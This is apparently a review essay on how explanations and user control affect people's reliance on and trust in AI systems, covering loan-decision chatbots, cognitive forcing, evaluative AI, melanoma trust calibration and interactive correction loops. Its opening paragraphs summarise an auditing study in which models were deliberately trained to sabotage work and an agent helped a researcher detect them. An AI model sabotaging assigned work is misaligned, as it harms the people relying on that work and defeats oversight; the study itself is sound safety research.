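Agents and people may not need the same help. Karvonen and colleagues took four unusual behaviours that other researchers had traced with an internals tool, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts each time. A tool that suggests hypotheses may therefore add little for such an agent but a great deal for someone who has none. But Anthropic found that its agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person would not, and it warns against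 drawing firm conclusions about which tools would help human auditors.

One game combined the two. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two that were not saboteurs. An agent held about 2,100 test conversations and wrote a report on each model. A researcher who does this kind of audit at the company then had two hours to classify the five models and got all of them right, which would happen one time in 32 by random guessing.

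The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but these were easy to miss among thousands of other conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. However, the models had not learned to hide what they were doing, and nobody audited them without the agent, so the result does not show how much the agent helped the researcher.

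## Loan decisions: interactive explanations and overreliance

An auditor can spend hours examining a model before judging it, but a loan officer has to decide about one applicant at a time. She may know that her model is sometimes wrong without knowing whether it is wrong about this applicant. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether interactive explanations help people decide when to follow such a model's advice.

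### Five versions of the same advice

The 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Each application listed 11 features, such as income, loan amount and credit history. People first decided alone and named the three features that influenced them most. Then they saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. They earned £4, plus five pence for every correct decision.

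The researchers chose applications on which the model was right seven times out of ten. In a pilot study, 20 people without advice were right about 60% of the time, so most people had something to gain from the model but could not safely follow it every time. There were five groups of about 61 people:

- **Advice only:** the prediction with no explanation.
- **Dashboard:** the prediction and five kinds of explanation under separate tabs. These were feature importance, a counterfactual, a chart of how one feature affects predictions in general, the steps a decision tree took to reach the prediction, and what-if editing.
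- **Scripted chat:** the same five explanations, which people requested by picking ready-made questions.
- **Chat about the user's reasons:** the scripted chat, but it kept returning to the three features the person had named.
- **Language-model chat:** a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, which took typed questions and used the same five explanations to answer them.

### How people gave up right answers

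Self-reliance here means keeping a right first answer against wrong advice, and AI reliance means giving up a wrong one for right advice.

| Group | Self-reliance | AI reliance | Accuracy | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 52 |
| Chat about the user's reasons | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 45 |
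| Language-model chat | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 62 |

When the model wrongly disagreed with people who had judged an applicant correctly, those given only its advice, with no explanation, kept their answer 57% of the time, compared with 11% for those given the language-model chat.

All four groups with explanations were significantly less self-reliant than the group with advice only, and the language-model group was also less self-reliant than the dashboard group. For AI reliance, only the scripted chat was significantly better than advice only. That result is weak because the overall test's p-value (0.026) was above the 0.0125 threshold the researchers had set to correct for testing four hypotheses.

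Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and the published averages show why. People in the language-model group ended up agreeing with the model on 8.9 of the ten applications and were right about 6.3. Suppose they agreed with *w* of the three wrong predictions. Then they agreed with 8.9 − *w* right predictions and rejected 3 − *w* wrong ones, which makes 11.9 − 2*w* right answers. For this to equal 6.3, *w* must be 2.8. The same calculation works for every group:

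| Group | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| Scripted chat | 90% | 87% |
| Chat about the user's reasons | 85% | 85% |
| Language-model chat | 87% | 93% |

These figures include cases where people agreed with the model from the start. People who saw explanations agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the advice-only group, the language-model group got about 0.8 more answers right where the model was right and 0.7 fewer where it was wrong. The gain and loss nearly cancel out because the model was right 70% of the time. If people agreed at the same rates with a model that was right less than about two thirds of the time, the language-model group would do worse than the advice-only group.

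### Three wrong predictions and a late addition

Everyone judged the same ten applications, so all the evidence on overreliance comes from three of the model's predictions that were wrong. A person who is right 60% of the time will first answer only about two of these correctly, so her self-reliance score depends on one or two decisions. The published spreads are nearly as large as a scale from 0 to 1 allows, which suggests that most people scored exactly 0 or 1.

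An average over 61 scores is still informative. By a rough calculation, self-reliance was between 0.32 and 0.60 lower with the language-model chat than with advice only, and between 0.05 and 0.31 lower than with the dashboard. The difference between the dashboard and the scripted chat could be in either direction. These ranges account for sampling different people, but not different applications. The model was highly confident in two of its three wrong predictions, and people might have resisted other mistakes more easily.

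He and colleagues recruited the language-model group separately, as a follow-up to the preregistered study, so they did not randomly assign people between this chat and the other versions. Its members also spent an average of 62 minutes on a study that the researchers had expected to take 30, and some may have stopped questioning the model because they wanted to finish.

People may also have treated the chatbot as a second adviser. In some of their 1,946 messages, they asked for its opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. A chatbot that draws on explanations of the model's prediction will probably repeat the reasons for that prediction, which users can mistake for independent support.

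### Is it an illusion of understanding?

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, which led them to trust the model too much. Some earlier evidence supports this. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, cites a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who engaged with explanations seemed to believe they understood them and became overconfident in their decisions. In a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues, which Miller also cites, this happened even when the explanations contained no useful information.

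He and colleagues infer the illusion from overreliance in the loan experiment rather than measuring it directly, but people can follow wrong advice for other reasons. One direct test is to have people rate their understanding, explain how the model works, and then rate their understanding again. If the rating falls, they had overestimated what they knew.

There is also no good evidence that the chats made people feel they understood more. The abstract says the conversational interface improved understanding more than the dashboard did, but the hypothesis test found no significant difference in self-reported understanding between the dashboard and the two scripted chats. The abstract also says the conversational interface increased trust more. People with the dashboard or a scripted chat did rate the system as more understandable and predictable than people with only advice did, but the chats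 did not differ significantly from the dashboard.

The language-model group abandoned the most correct answers, but its average trust ratings were slightly, though not significantly, lower than those of the other groups with explanations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the better conversation led to overreliance by raising trust.

The correlations are also ambiguous. People who felt they understood the important features better were less self-reliant (r = −0.29), which is consistent with the illusion. But so were people who scored higher on the study's objective measure of understanding (r = −0.30). Those with higher objective scores were also more accurate overall, while those who felt they understood the features better were not.

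That objective measure is flawed because it compared the three features that people said had influenced their own decision with the features that mattered most to the model. A loan officer who knows exactly how the model works but disagrees with it would score badly, while one who adopts the model's reasons would score well and also agree with it more often. The language-model group scored significantly worse than the other groups with explanations. Its members may have understood the model less, or accepted its answers without adopting its reasons.

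### Static against interactive explanations

None of the five groups got a static explanation. Even the dashboard let people choose explanations and edit the application. The large drop in self-reliance between the advice-only group and the dashboard group could therefore come from being able to interact with the explanations or simply from having them.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compared the two forms directly in experiments on three tasks, each with 1,296 people. In the first task, people predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and picked the person's profession from five options.

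The static explanation coloured the features or words that counted for or against the prediction. The interactive one also let people change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. People studied five or six training examples and then judged 20 cases. Some saw explanations only during training, and one group had no AI help at any stage.

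Half of the 20 cases were of a kind the model had not seen in training. The researchers trained the models for defendants on people aged at least 25 or 26 and then also tested them on younger ones. They trained the profession model on longer biographies and also tested it on shorter ones. This table gives the percentage of correct answers for the models and for people without help:

| Task | Model, familiar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases | People, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases |
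|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 68.4 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 55.9 |
| Reoffending | 65.5 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| Profession | 84.1 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 68.4 |

People were not significantly more accurate with interactive explanations than with static ones in any task, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. Interactive explanations also did not make people less likely to agree with wrong predictions. In the release task, the group that had interactive explanations throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often, though not significantly more often than with static ones. With 216 people per group, these experiments should have detected fairly small differences.

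In the release task, people agreed with wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. The same was true of people who never saw the model's predictions and could agree with them only by coincidence, so the explanations can't account for the difference.

Despite this, people in both tasks about defendants were more likely to find the assistance useful when it was interactive. They may have valued being able to explore, or they may have felt better informed than they were. In a pilot study with 15 people, some barely used the controls. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

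Interaction also changed which features people said had influenced their own decisions. They named age and type of offence more often in the release task, and race and sex more often in the reoffending task. Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations reinforce people's biases, although they note that race does help predict the outcome in the reoffending data. If changing a defendant's race flips the prediction, the user has learned that the model's output can depend on race, which an auditor would want to know. But the participants may have taken it as a reason to consider race themselves.

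The comparison makes it less likely that interaction caused the drop in self-reliance between advice only and the dashboard. It provides no evidence about the further drop with the language-model chat, because nobody in these experiments could talk to a chatbot. It also does not show that static explanations cause overreliance, since no group saw predictions without explanations.

Wrong advice can do harm even when it comes without an explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment on tutoring decisions. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw only its answer did significantly worse than people who saw no answer. Among those who saw only the answer, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and people recruited online on 76%.

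### Making people think first

*Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts most remedies for overreliance into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Cognitive forcing, for example, gets people to weigh the evidence by changing the decision process to interrupt quick, automatic judgements.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of presenting an AI's advice to 199 people. They looked at pictures of meals, and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. Some people saw its advice at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

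| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but did not come close to removing it. On meals where the AI was wrong, people with no AI still did much better. Across all meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, 56% with the AI but no forcing, and 42% with no AI. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, forcing must have lowered success where the AI was right by about five percentage points, from 72% to 67%.

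People also found the forcing designs more complex. People who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. The benefit of forcing varied more between people on the complete task, which included finding the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, but not those who enjoy it less. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so it is unclear whether deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

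The loan experiment already included this remedy, because everyone decided before seeing the advice. People in the language-model group still abandoned nearly all their right answers. They might have done even worse without the initial decision, but a bank that plans to add a chatbot should not expect that step to protect its loan officers from overreliance.

### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

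Miller argues that forcing people to wait doesn't solve the underlying problem, because the AI still explains only its own recommendation. He compares two friends who give good advice: Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why, and Prudence, who asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. He proposes making AI systems more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

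In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion with seven possible causes. The software narrows these down to three without picking one. If the doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and bleeding support her suspicion, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. She can check the other two diagnoses in the same way.

Miller proposed this approach but did not test it in an experiment, and he acknowledges its weaknesses. People who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and evaluating several options takes more effort than accepting one. He recommends the approach for important decisions that people make rarely enough to have time for them. A loan officer who has to process a hundred applications a day would not have that time.

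Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea in two experiments on house prices. Their software calculates a weight of evidence for each feature:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false)

In an invented example, 80% of creditworthy applicants have a clean credit history, compared with 40% of the others, so a clean history has a weight of log 2, or +0.69, in favour of "creditworthy". 10% of creditworthy applicants ask for a very large loan, compared with 30% of the others, so such a request has a weight of log ⅓, or −1.10. The two weights add up to −0.41, which is mild evidence against "creditworthy". A loan officer who knows that a wealthy relative has guaranteed the loan can discount the weight for the large request.

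Participants judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third group, included to test Miller's idea, saw the evidence about all three price levels and no prediction. The third group made better decisions than the other two and relied less on wrong predictions than the first group, but it also made slightly less use of the model when it was right.

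The last group saw the evidence about every option, so the benefit may come from having more information than the other groups rather than from having no recommendation. People could also partly reconstruct the hidden prediction by looking for the option with the most evidence in its favour. The evidence comes from the same model as the prediction, so if that model gives bathrooms too much weight, as the apartment model did, the evidence will too. This matters because people who saw the evidence about all three options relied on it more, and on their own background knowledge less, than the other groups did.

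The loan experiment's chat about the user's reasons was inspired by Miller, but it did no better than the ordinary scripted chat. This is weak evidence against Miller's proposal, because the chat still gave a recommendation, which he wanted to avoid, and it discussed the features people had considered rather than the evidence for and against their decision.

Sources that people can check are another form of evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. A loan prediction has no comparable source, because nobody can look up whether an applicant will repay.

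### Showing people a model's limitations

A simpler remedy is to tell people in advance where a model is weak. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in the UK and a model that predicts whether a skin lesion is a melanoma. The static display showed a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a heat map.

During the introduction, one group saw no example predictions. Three other groups saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction. Everyone then rated their trust in 15 predictions on a scale from 0 to 100.

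Learning about the limitations did not make people more wary. The average rating was about 73 in the group that saw the limitations and 67 in the group that saw no examples, but these groups differed in more than the information about limitations. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples but not the distorted pictures. That difference was about two points and not significant.

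Higher trust could still be better calibrated if people had trusted the model too little before. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the model's performance, including its accuracy. The group that saw the limitations differed significantly from the group with no examples on only three of the six measures. The study also found no evidence that calibration improved as people worked through the 15 cases.

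The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the introduction explained a further 3%. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how well the model was doing. But the model's performance differed between sets, so calibration, the gap between trust and performance, would have varied even if everyone had given the same rating. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

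The experiment measured trust but not reliance, because participants didn't have to make a diagnosis and then decide whether to change it. So it cannot show whether a warning would stop people from following wrong advice.

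## Correcting and adjusting a system: what control does to trust

Ventura and colleagues showed people the weaknesses of a melanoma model, but this did not make them warier. People might take a weakness more seriously if they could do something about it. A user who can correct a model has a practical reason to look for its faults and may learn how it works by seeing what the corrections change. But people may also like a system more because they can change it, whether or not it is any good.

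### How the correction loop works

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built an early tool for this called EluciDebug. It looks like an email program and sorts messages about hockey and baseball into folders. Its classifier estimates how common each word is in each folder:

probability of a word = (occurrences of the word + virtual occurrences) ÷ (the same sum for all words)

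The number of virtual occurrences of a word in a folder is normally 1, so that a word the program has never seen there doesn't get a probability of zero. EluciDebug lets the user raise this number by dragging a bar, which makes the word stronger evidence for that folder. The user can also add or remove words.

Suppose a message about baseball contains two words the program uses, "Toronto" and "pitcher", and the folders are equally full.

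1. The program files the message under hockey and shows why. "Toronto" is six times as common in hockey messages, and "pitcher" is three times as common in baseball messages. That makes the odds 6 to 3 for hockey, or a confidence of 67%.
2. The user knows that Toronto has a baseball team too, so she removes that word.
3. The program recalculates. Only "pitcher" is left, so the odds are now 3 to 1 for baseball, a confidence of 75%.
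4. The program applies the change to all other messages and highlights those that have switched folders.
5. She checks these messages and undoes the change if it did more harm than good.

If she had just moved the message to the baseball folder, the program would have gained one more example, but it might not have learned that "Toronto" was the problem.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for image classifiers. For example, if an explanation shows that a classifier relies on the background of an X-ray, a doctor marks the background as irrelevant and the software uses her feedback to update the classifier.

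### What people learned from correcting

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the message-sorting program as accurate as possible. The program started with only ten sorted messages. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, which they could train only by sorting messages. Everyone then predicted how a similar program would sort 12 short messages and gave their reasons. The researchers scored only the reasons.

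| What people had to recognise | EluciDebug | No explanations | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious words, such as "hockey" | 7.3 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Words with no obvious link to the topic | 6.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| The effect of folder size | 1.8 | 0.6 | 8 |
| Total | 15.8 | 10.4 | 24 |

EluciDebug users scored 52% higher on this test of objective understanding. However, they could both read the explanations and correct them, so the experiment cannot show whether correcting taught them anything that reading alone would not have. During the test, they also had a sheet listing the program's important words, and the other group did not. About three quarters of their advantage came from the less obvious words, which such a sheet would reveal.

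EluciDebug users also produced better classifiers, with an average score of 0.85 compared with 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the other group had sorted almost four times as many messages, and three EluciDebug users had sorted none. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the sorted messages instead of a short list, the other group's classifiers scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. Being able to correct the program's reasons may have distracted people from the duller job of giving it examples.

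### A weak model and a strong one

Kulesza and colleagues did not measure trust, but *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) did, using messages about the same two sports. It reports two experiments with 180 people each, one with a model that was 76.5% accurate and one with a model that was 94.4% accurate. Participants imagined they were sorting their boss's email and reviewed 20 messages. Half saw the three words that most influenced each prediction. Participants also either gave no feedback, confirmed or corrected the model's label, or named three words it should use. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the model would learn from it afterwards.

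With the weak model, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, and feedback did the opposite. Of those who saw explanations but could not respond to them, 73% said that using the model would frustrate them, compared with 48% of those who could name better words. Many of the highlighted words were poor evidence for either sport, so the explanations showed how badly the model worked.

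Naming words raised people's trust in the weak model but lowered their opinion of its accuracy. They may have been thinking of how the model would perform once it had improved. About three quarters of those who named words expected it to do better on new messages. When the researchers later applied the feedback, average accuracy did rise, to 86.2% with the suggested words and 83.6% with the corrected labels. But just over half of the people who had given no feedback also thought the model would now get a message right that it had previously got wrong.

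The two experiments used the same procedure and the same 20 messages, so comparing them gives a rough check on trust calibration. This table shows how many people agreed that they would trust the model to sort the messages.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no feedback | 57% | 90% |
| No explanation, correct the label | 73% | 70% |
| No explanation, name words | 77% | 63% |
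| Explanation, no feedback | 30% | 73% |
| Explanation, correct the label | 38% | 77% |
| Explanation, name words | 45% | 83% |

Without explanations or feedback, people trusted the strong model more often than the weak one, by 33 points. That gap disappeared among people who gave feedback without seeing explanations, and those who named words trusted the weak model more often. With explanations, the strong model led by about 40 points whether or not people could give feedback. Control alone therefore seems to have made trust a worse guide to reliability, and explanations seem to have prevented this.

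Smith-Renner and colleagues did not test this comparison, and each percentage comes from only about 30 people. By a rough calculation, naming words without an explanation shifted the gap between the models by 47 points, with a 95% interval from about 16 to 78. Some of the shift could be because people hoped the models would improve, since the weak model had more room to do so. But the weak model would still have been less accurate than the strong one after learning from the feedback.

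### When correcting lowers trust

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found the opposite effect on trust. Its 153 participants reviewed photographs in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces and was right 80% of the time. People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who did not, even when the system improved during the session. The researchers suspect that people remember errors better after spending time fixing them.

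The researchers describe the lower estimates as underestimation, so the people who made corrections thought the system was worse than it was. If their estimates had instead fallen from 90% to the system's actual accuracy of 80%, correcting would have made them more realistic. The trust ratings are harder to judge, because no point on a questionnaire scale corresponds to being right 80% of the time. A face detector with that accuracy might be adequate for sorting holiday photographs but not for unlocking a door.

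The people who corrected boxes also believed that the system was learning from them, while the others thought their answers were for quality control. To separate the effect of correcting from the effect of this belief, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reused some of the earlier data and added two new groups, for a total of 107 people. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference.

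The effect of correcting was weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, correcting lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the detailed results show no significant difference in trust. The difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance, with a reported p-value of 0.050, though the published statistics imply about 0.057. However, people who corrected boxes were significantly more inclined to think the system had got worse.

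Honeycutt and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, on a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It too was right 80% of the time. Some participants could change the five words that the program listed to explain its choices. Correcting these words had no significant effect on participants' trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy.

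The researchers' explanation is that a face is either in a box or not, so correcting a box is just cleaning up after the system. Which words are most important is partly a matter of opinion, so correcting the system's choices feels more like teaching it to think as you do. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including the material and the number of items. The contrast is also weaker than it looks, because the 2026 face experiment didn't find a significant drop in trust either.

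In all three experiments, people's estimates of the system's accuracy changed from round to round, although the actual accuracy stayed at 80%. People thought the face detector got worse and the text program got better, whether or not they made corrections, so their estimates were not well calibrated.

The researchers also planted a defect in the text program by reversing the meaning of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that the program treated these words as signs of a history book. The experiments could have tested whether correcting explanations helps people find a defect, but they measured only trust and people's impressions of the program.

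### Good and bad explanations in a different order

A user in a correction loop sees one explanation after another, so a run of early mistakes could affect how she judges the rest. Pesenti and colleagues tested this by having 359 people check 40 blurred photographs. Each photograph had one face and a box showing where a fictitious classifier had found it. People had six seconds to confirm or move the box.

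For every participant, 60% of the boxes were correct overall. In one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half of the session to 80% in the second. In another it fell from 80% to 40%, and in the third it stayed at 60%.

The order made almost no difference to the quality of the corrections. In every group, people's boxes covered about three quarters of the face on average. Trust didn't differ either, with average ratings between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7.

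People who saw most of the mistakes early did stick less closely to wrong boxes on difficult photographs. Their final boxes overlapped with the classifier's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Pesenti and colleagues call this a small effect, but even perfect corrections would overlap by 12.5% on average, because half of the wrong boxes already covered a quarter of the face. Subtracting that leaves 6.5 percentage points for the group that saw mistakes early, a little more than half of the 11.5 points for the others.

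In a second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions. In the first, the model's boxes were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that the model had been learning from users' feedback. In the second session, all groups saw the same photographs and boxes, and 60% of the boxes were right. The groups no longer differed significantly in their trust or their agreement with the model, and the quality of their corrections hardly differed. People may have judged the supposedly updated model afresh, which is what good calibration requires.

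This agrees with the 2020 experiment, in which changes in accuracy between rounds did not significantly affect trust. It does not show whether correcting lowers trust, because everyone in the studies by Pesenti and colleagues made corrections. They also cite a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied too much on a system after seeing it do well early on. Those people chose which items to inspect but could not correct the system.

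Pesenti and colleagues consider the corrections good enough for the loop to work. That seems right for easy photographs, where people's boxes covered 88% of the face in the first experiment. On difficult ones the boxes covered only 62%, and a model trained on them would learn some of the users' mistakes.

### Slight adjustments and controls that do nothing

People often give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it would improve their results. In a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it slightly. Honeycutt and colleagues cite this as evidence that even minimal control can overcome people's aversion to flawed algorithms. This control differs from the correction loop because a person can adjust a forecast without examining the reasons behind it or repairing the algorithm.

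Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2018 that people were more satisfied with a social-media feed when it had control settings, even when the settings did nothing. Satisfaction is not the same as trust, but the result shows that people can value a control that has no effect.

Similarly, in the experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, the software paused for 45 seconds after each round, supposedly to learn from people's corrections, but it never changed. Participants in the face experiment who believed it was updating still gave an average rating of 4.7 out of 7 to the statement that the system correctly used their feedback.

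### Students who could steer their exercises

Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023), in *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*, separated having control from seeing what it does. They analysed the answers of 71 Belgian students aged 12 to 17 who used a website that recommends mathematics exercises. The site rates students and exercises on the same scale, as chess federations rate players, and estimates the chance of a correct answer:

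chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((exercise rating − student rating) ÷ 400))

The system looks for exercises that the student has about a 70% chance of answering correctly. For a student rated 1500, these are rated about 1353. A correct answer raises the student's rating and a wrong one lowers it.

One group had no control. Another could use a slider after every two exercises to raise or lower their rating by up to 10%, which made the next exercises harder or easier. The last group had the slider and a graph showing how their answers and slider use had changed their rating.

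Average trust, measured with a single seven-point question, was the same with the slider alone as without it. With both the slider and the graph, average trust was 0.78 points higher, and students rated the recommendations as more transparent. These gains are uncertain because each group had only 22 to 25 students and the researchers tested only for increases.

The graph may have helped students understand the recommendations, but it also showed most of them that they were improving, since most ratings rose during the session. Ooge and colleagues suggest that seeing this improvement made the site seem more benevolent. A graph of falling ratings would have been just as informative, but might not have raised trust.

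The students' comments suggest that control made them think about the system. Those with the slider commented about twice as often on whether the exercises suited their level, and some questioned whether an algorithm could judge this as well as a teacher. Thinking this way could eventually help students notice bad recommendations, but the experiment did not test that.

### Why acceptance need not track reliability

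The site chose exercises the same way for every group, so the extra trust among students who saw the graph doesn't show that their recommender was better. Control can also make recommendations worse. If the student rated 1500 moves the slider all the way up, her rating becomes 1650, and the site picks exercises rated about 1503. If her original rating was accurate, she has about a 50% chance of solving them, not the 70% the site is designed for. She may still prefer them because she chose the difficulty.

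People can accept a system because they feel in charge, expect it to improve or enjoy seeing their own progress, even when its outputs are wrong. They learn about its reliability from controlling it only if they use that control to test it, as some practitioners did when they steered an image classifier. A user learns something about the program when she removes "Toronto" and sees ten other messages move to the wrong folder, but not when she only sees a notice that the program is learning from her.

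Greater acceptance is still useful when people would otherwise reject a good system. Suppose a loan officer judges 65 out of 100 applicants correctly on her own, and a model judges 75 correctly. She refuses to use it until the bank lets her overrule it five times. She overrules three right predictions and two wrong ones, which leaves 74 correct decisions, nine more than she would have made alone.

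At another branch, the model is right about only 55 applicants. With the same five overrides, she may be just as willing to use it. If she uses the overrides equally badly, she ends up with 54 correct decisions, 11 fewer than without the model. She would then be relying too much on bad advice, as many people did in the loan experiment with interactive explanations.
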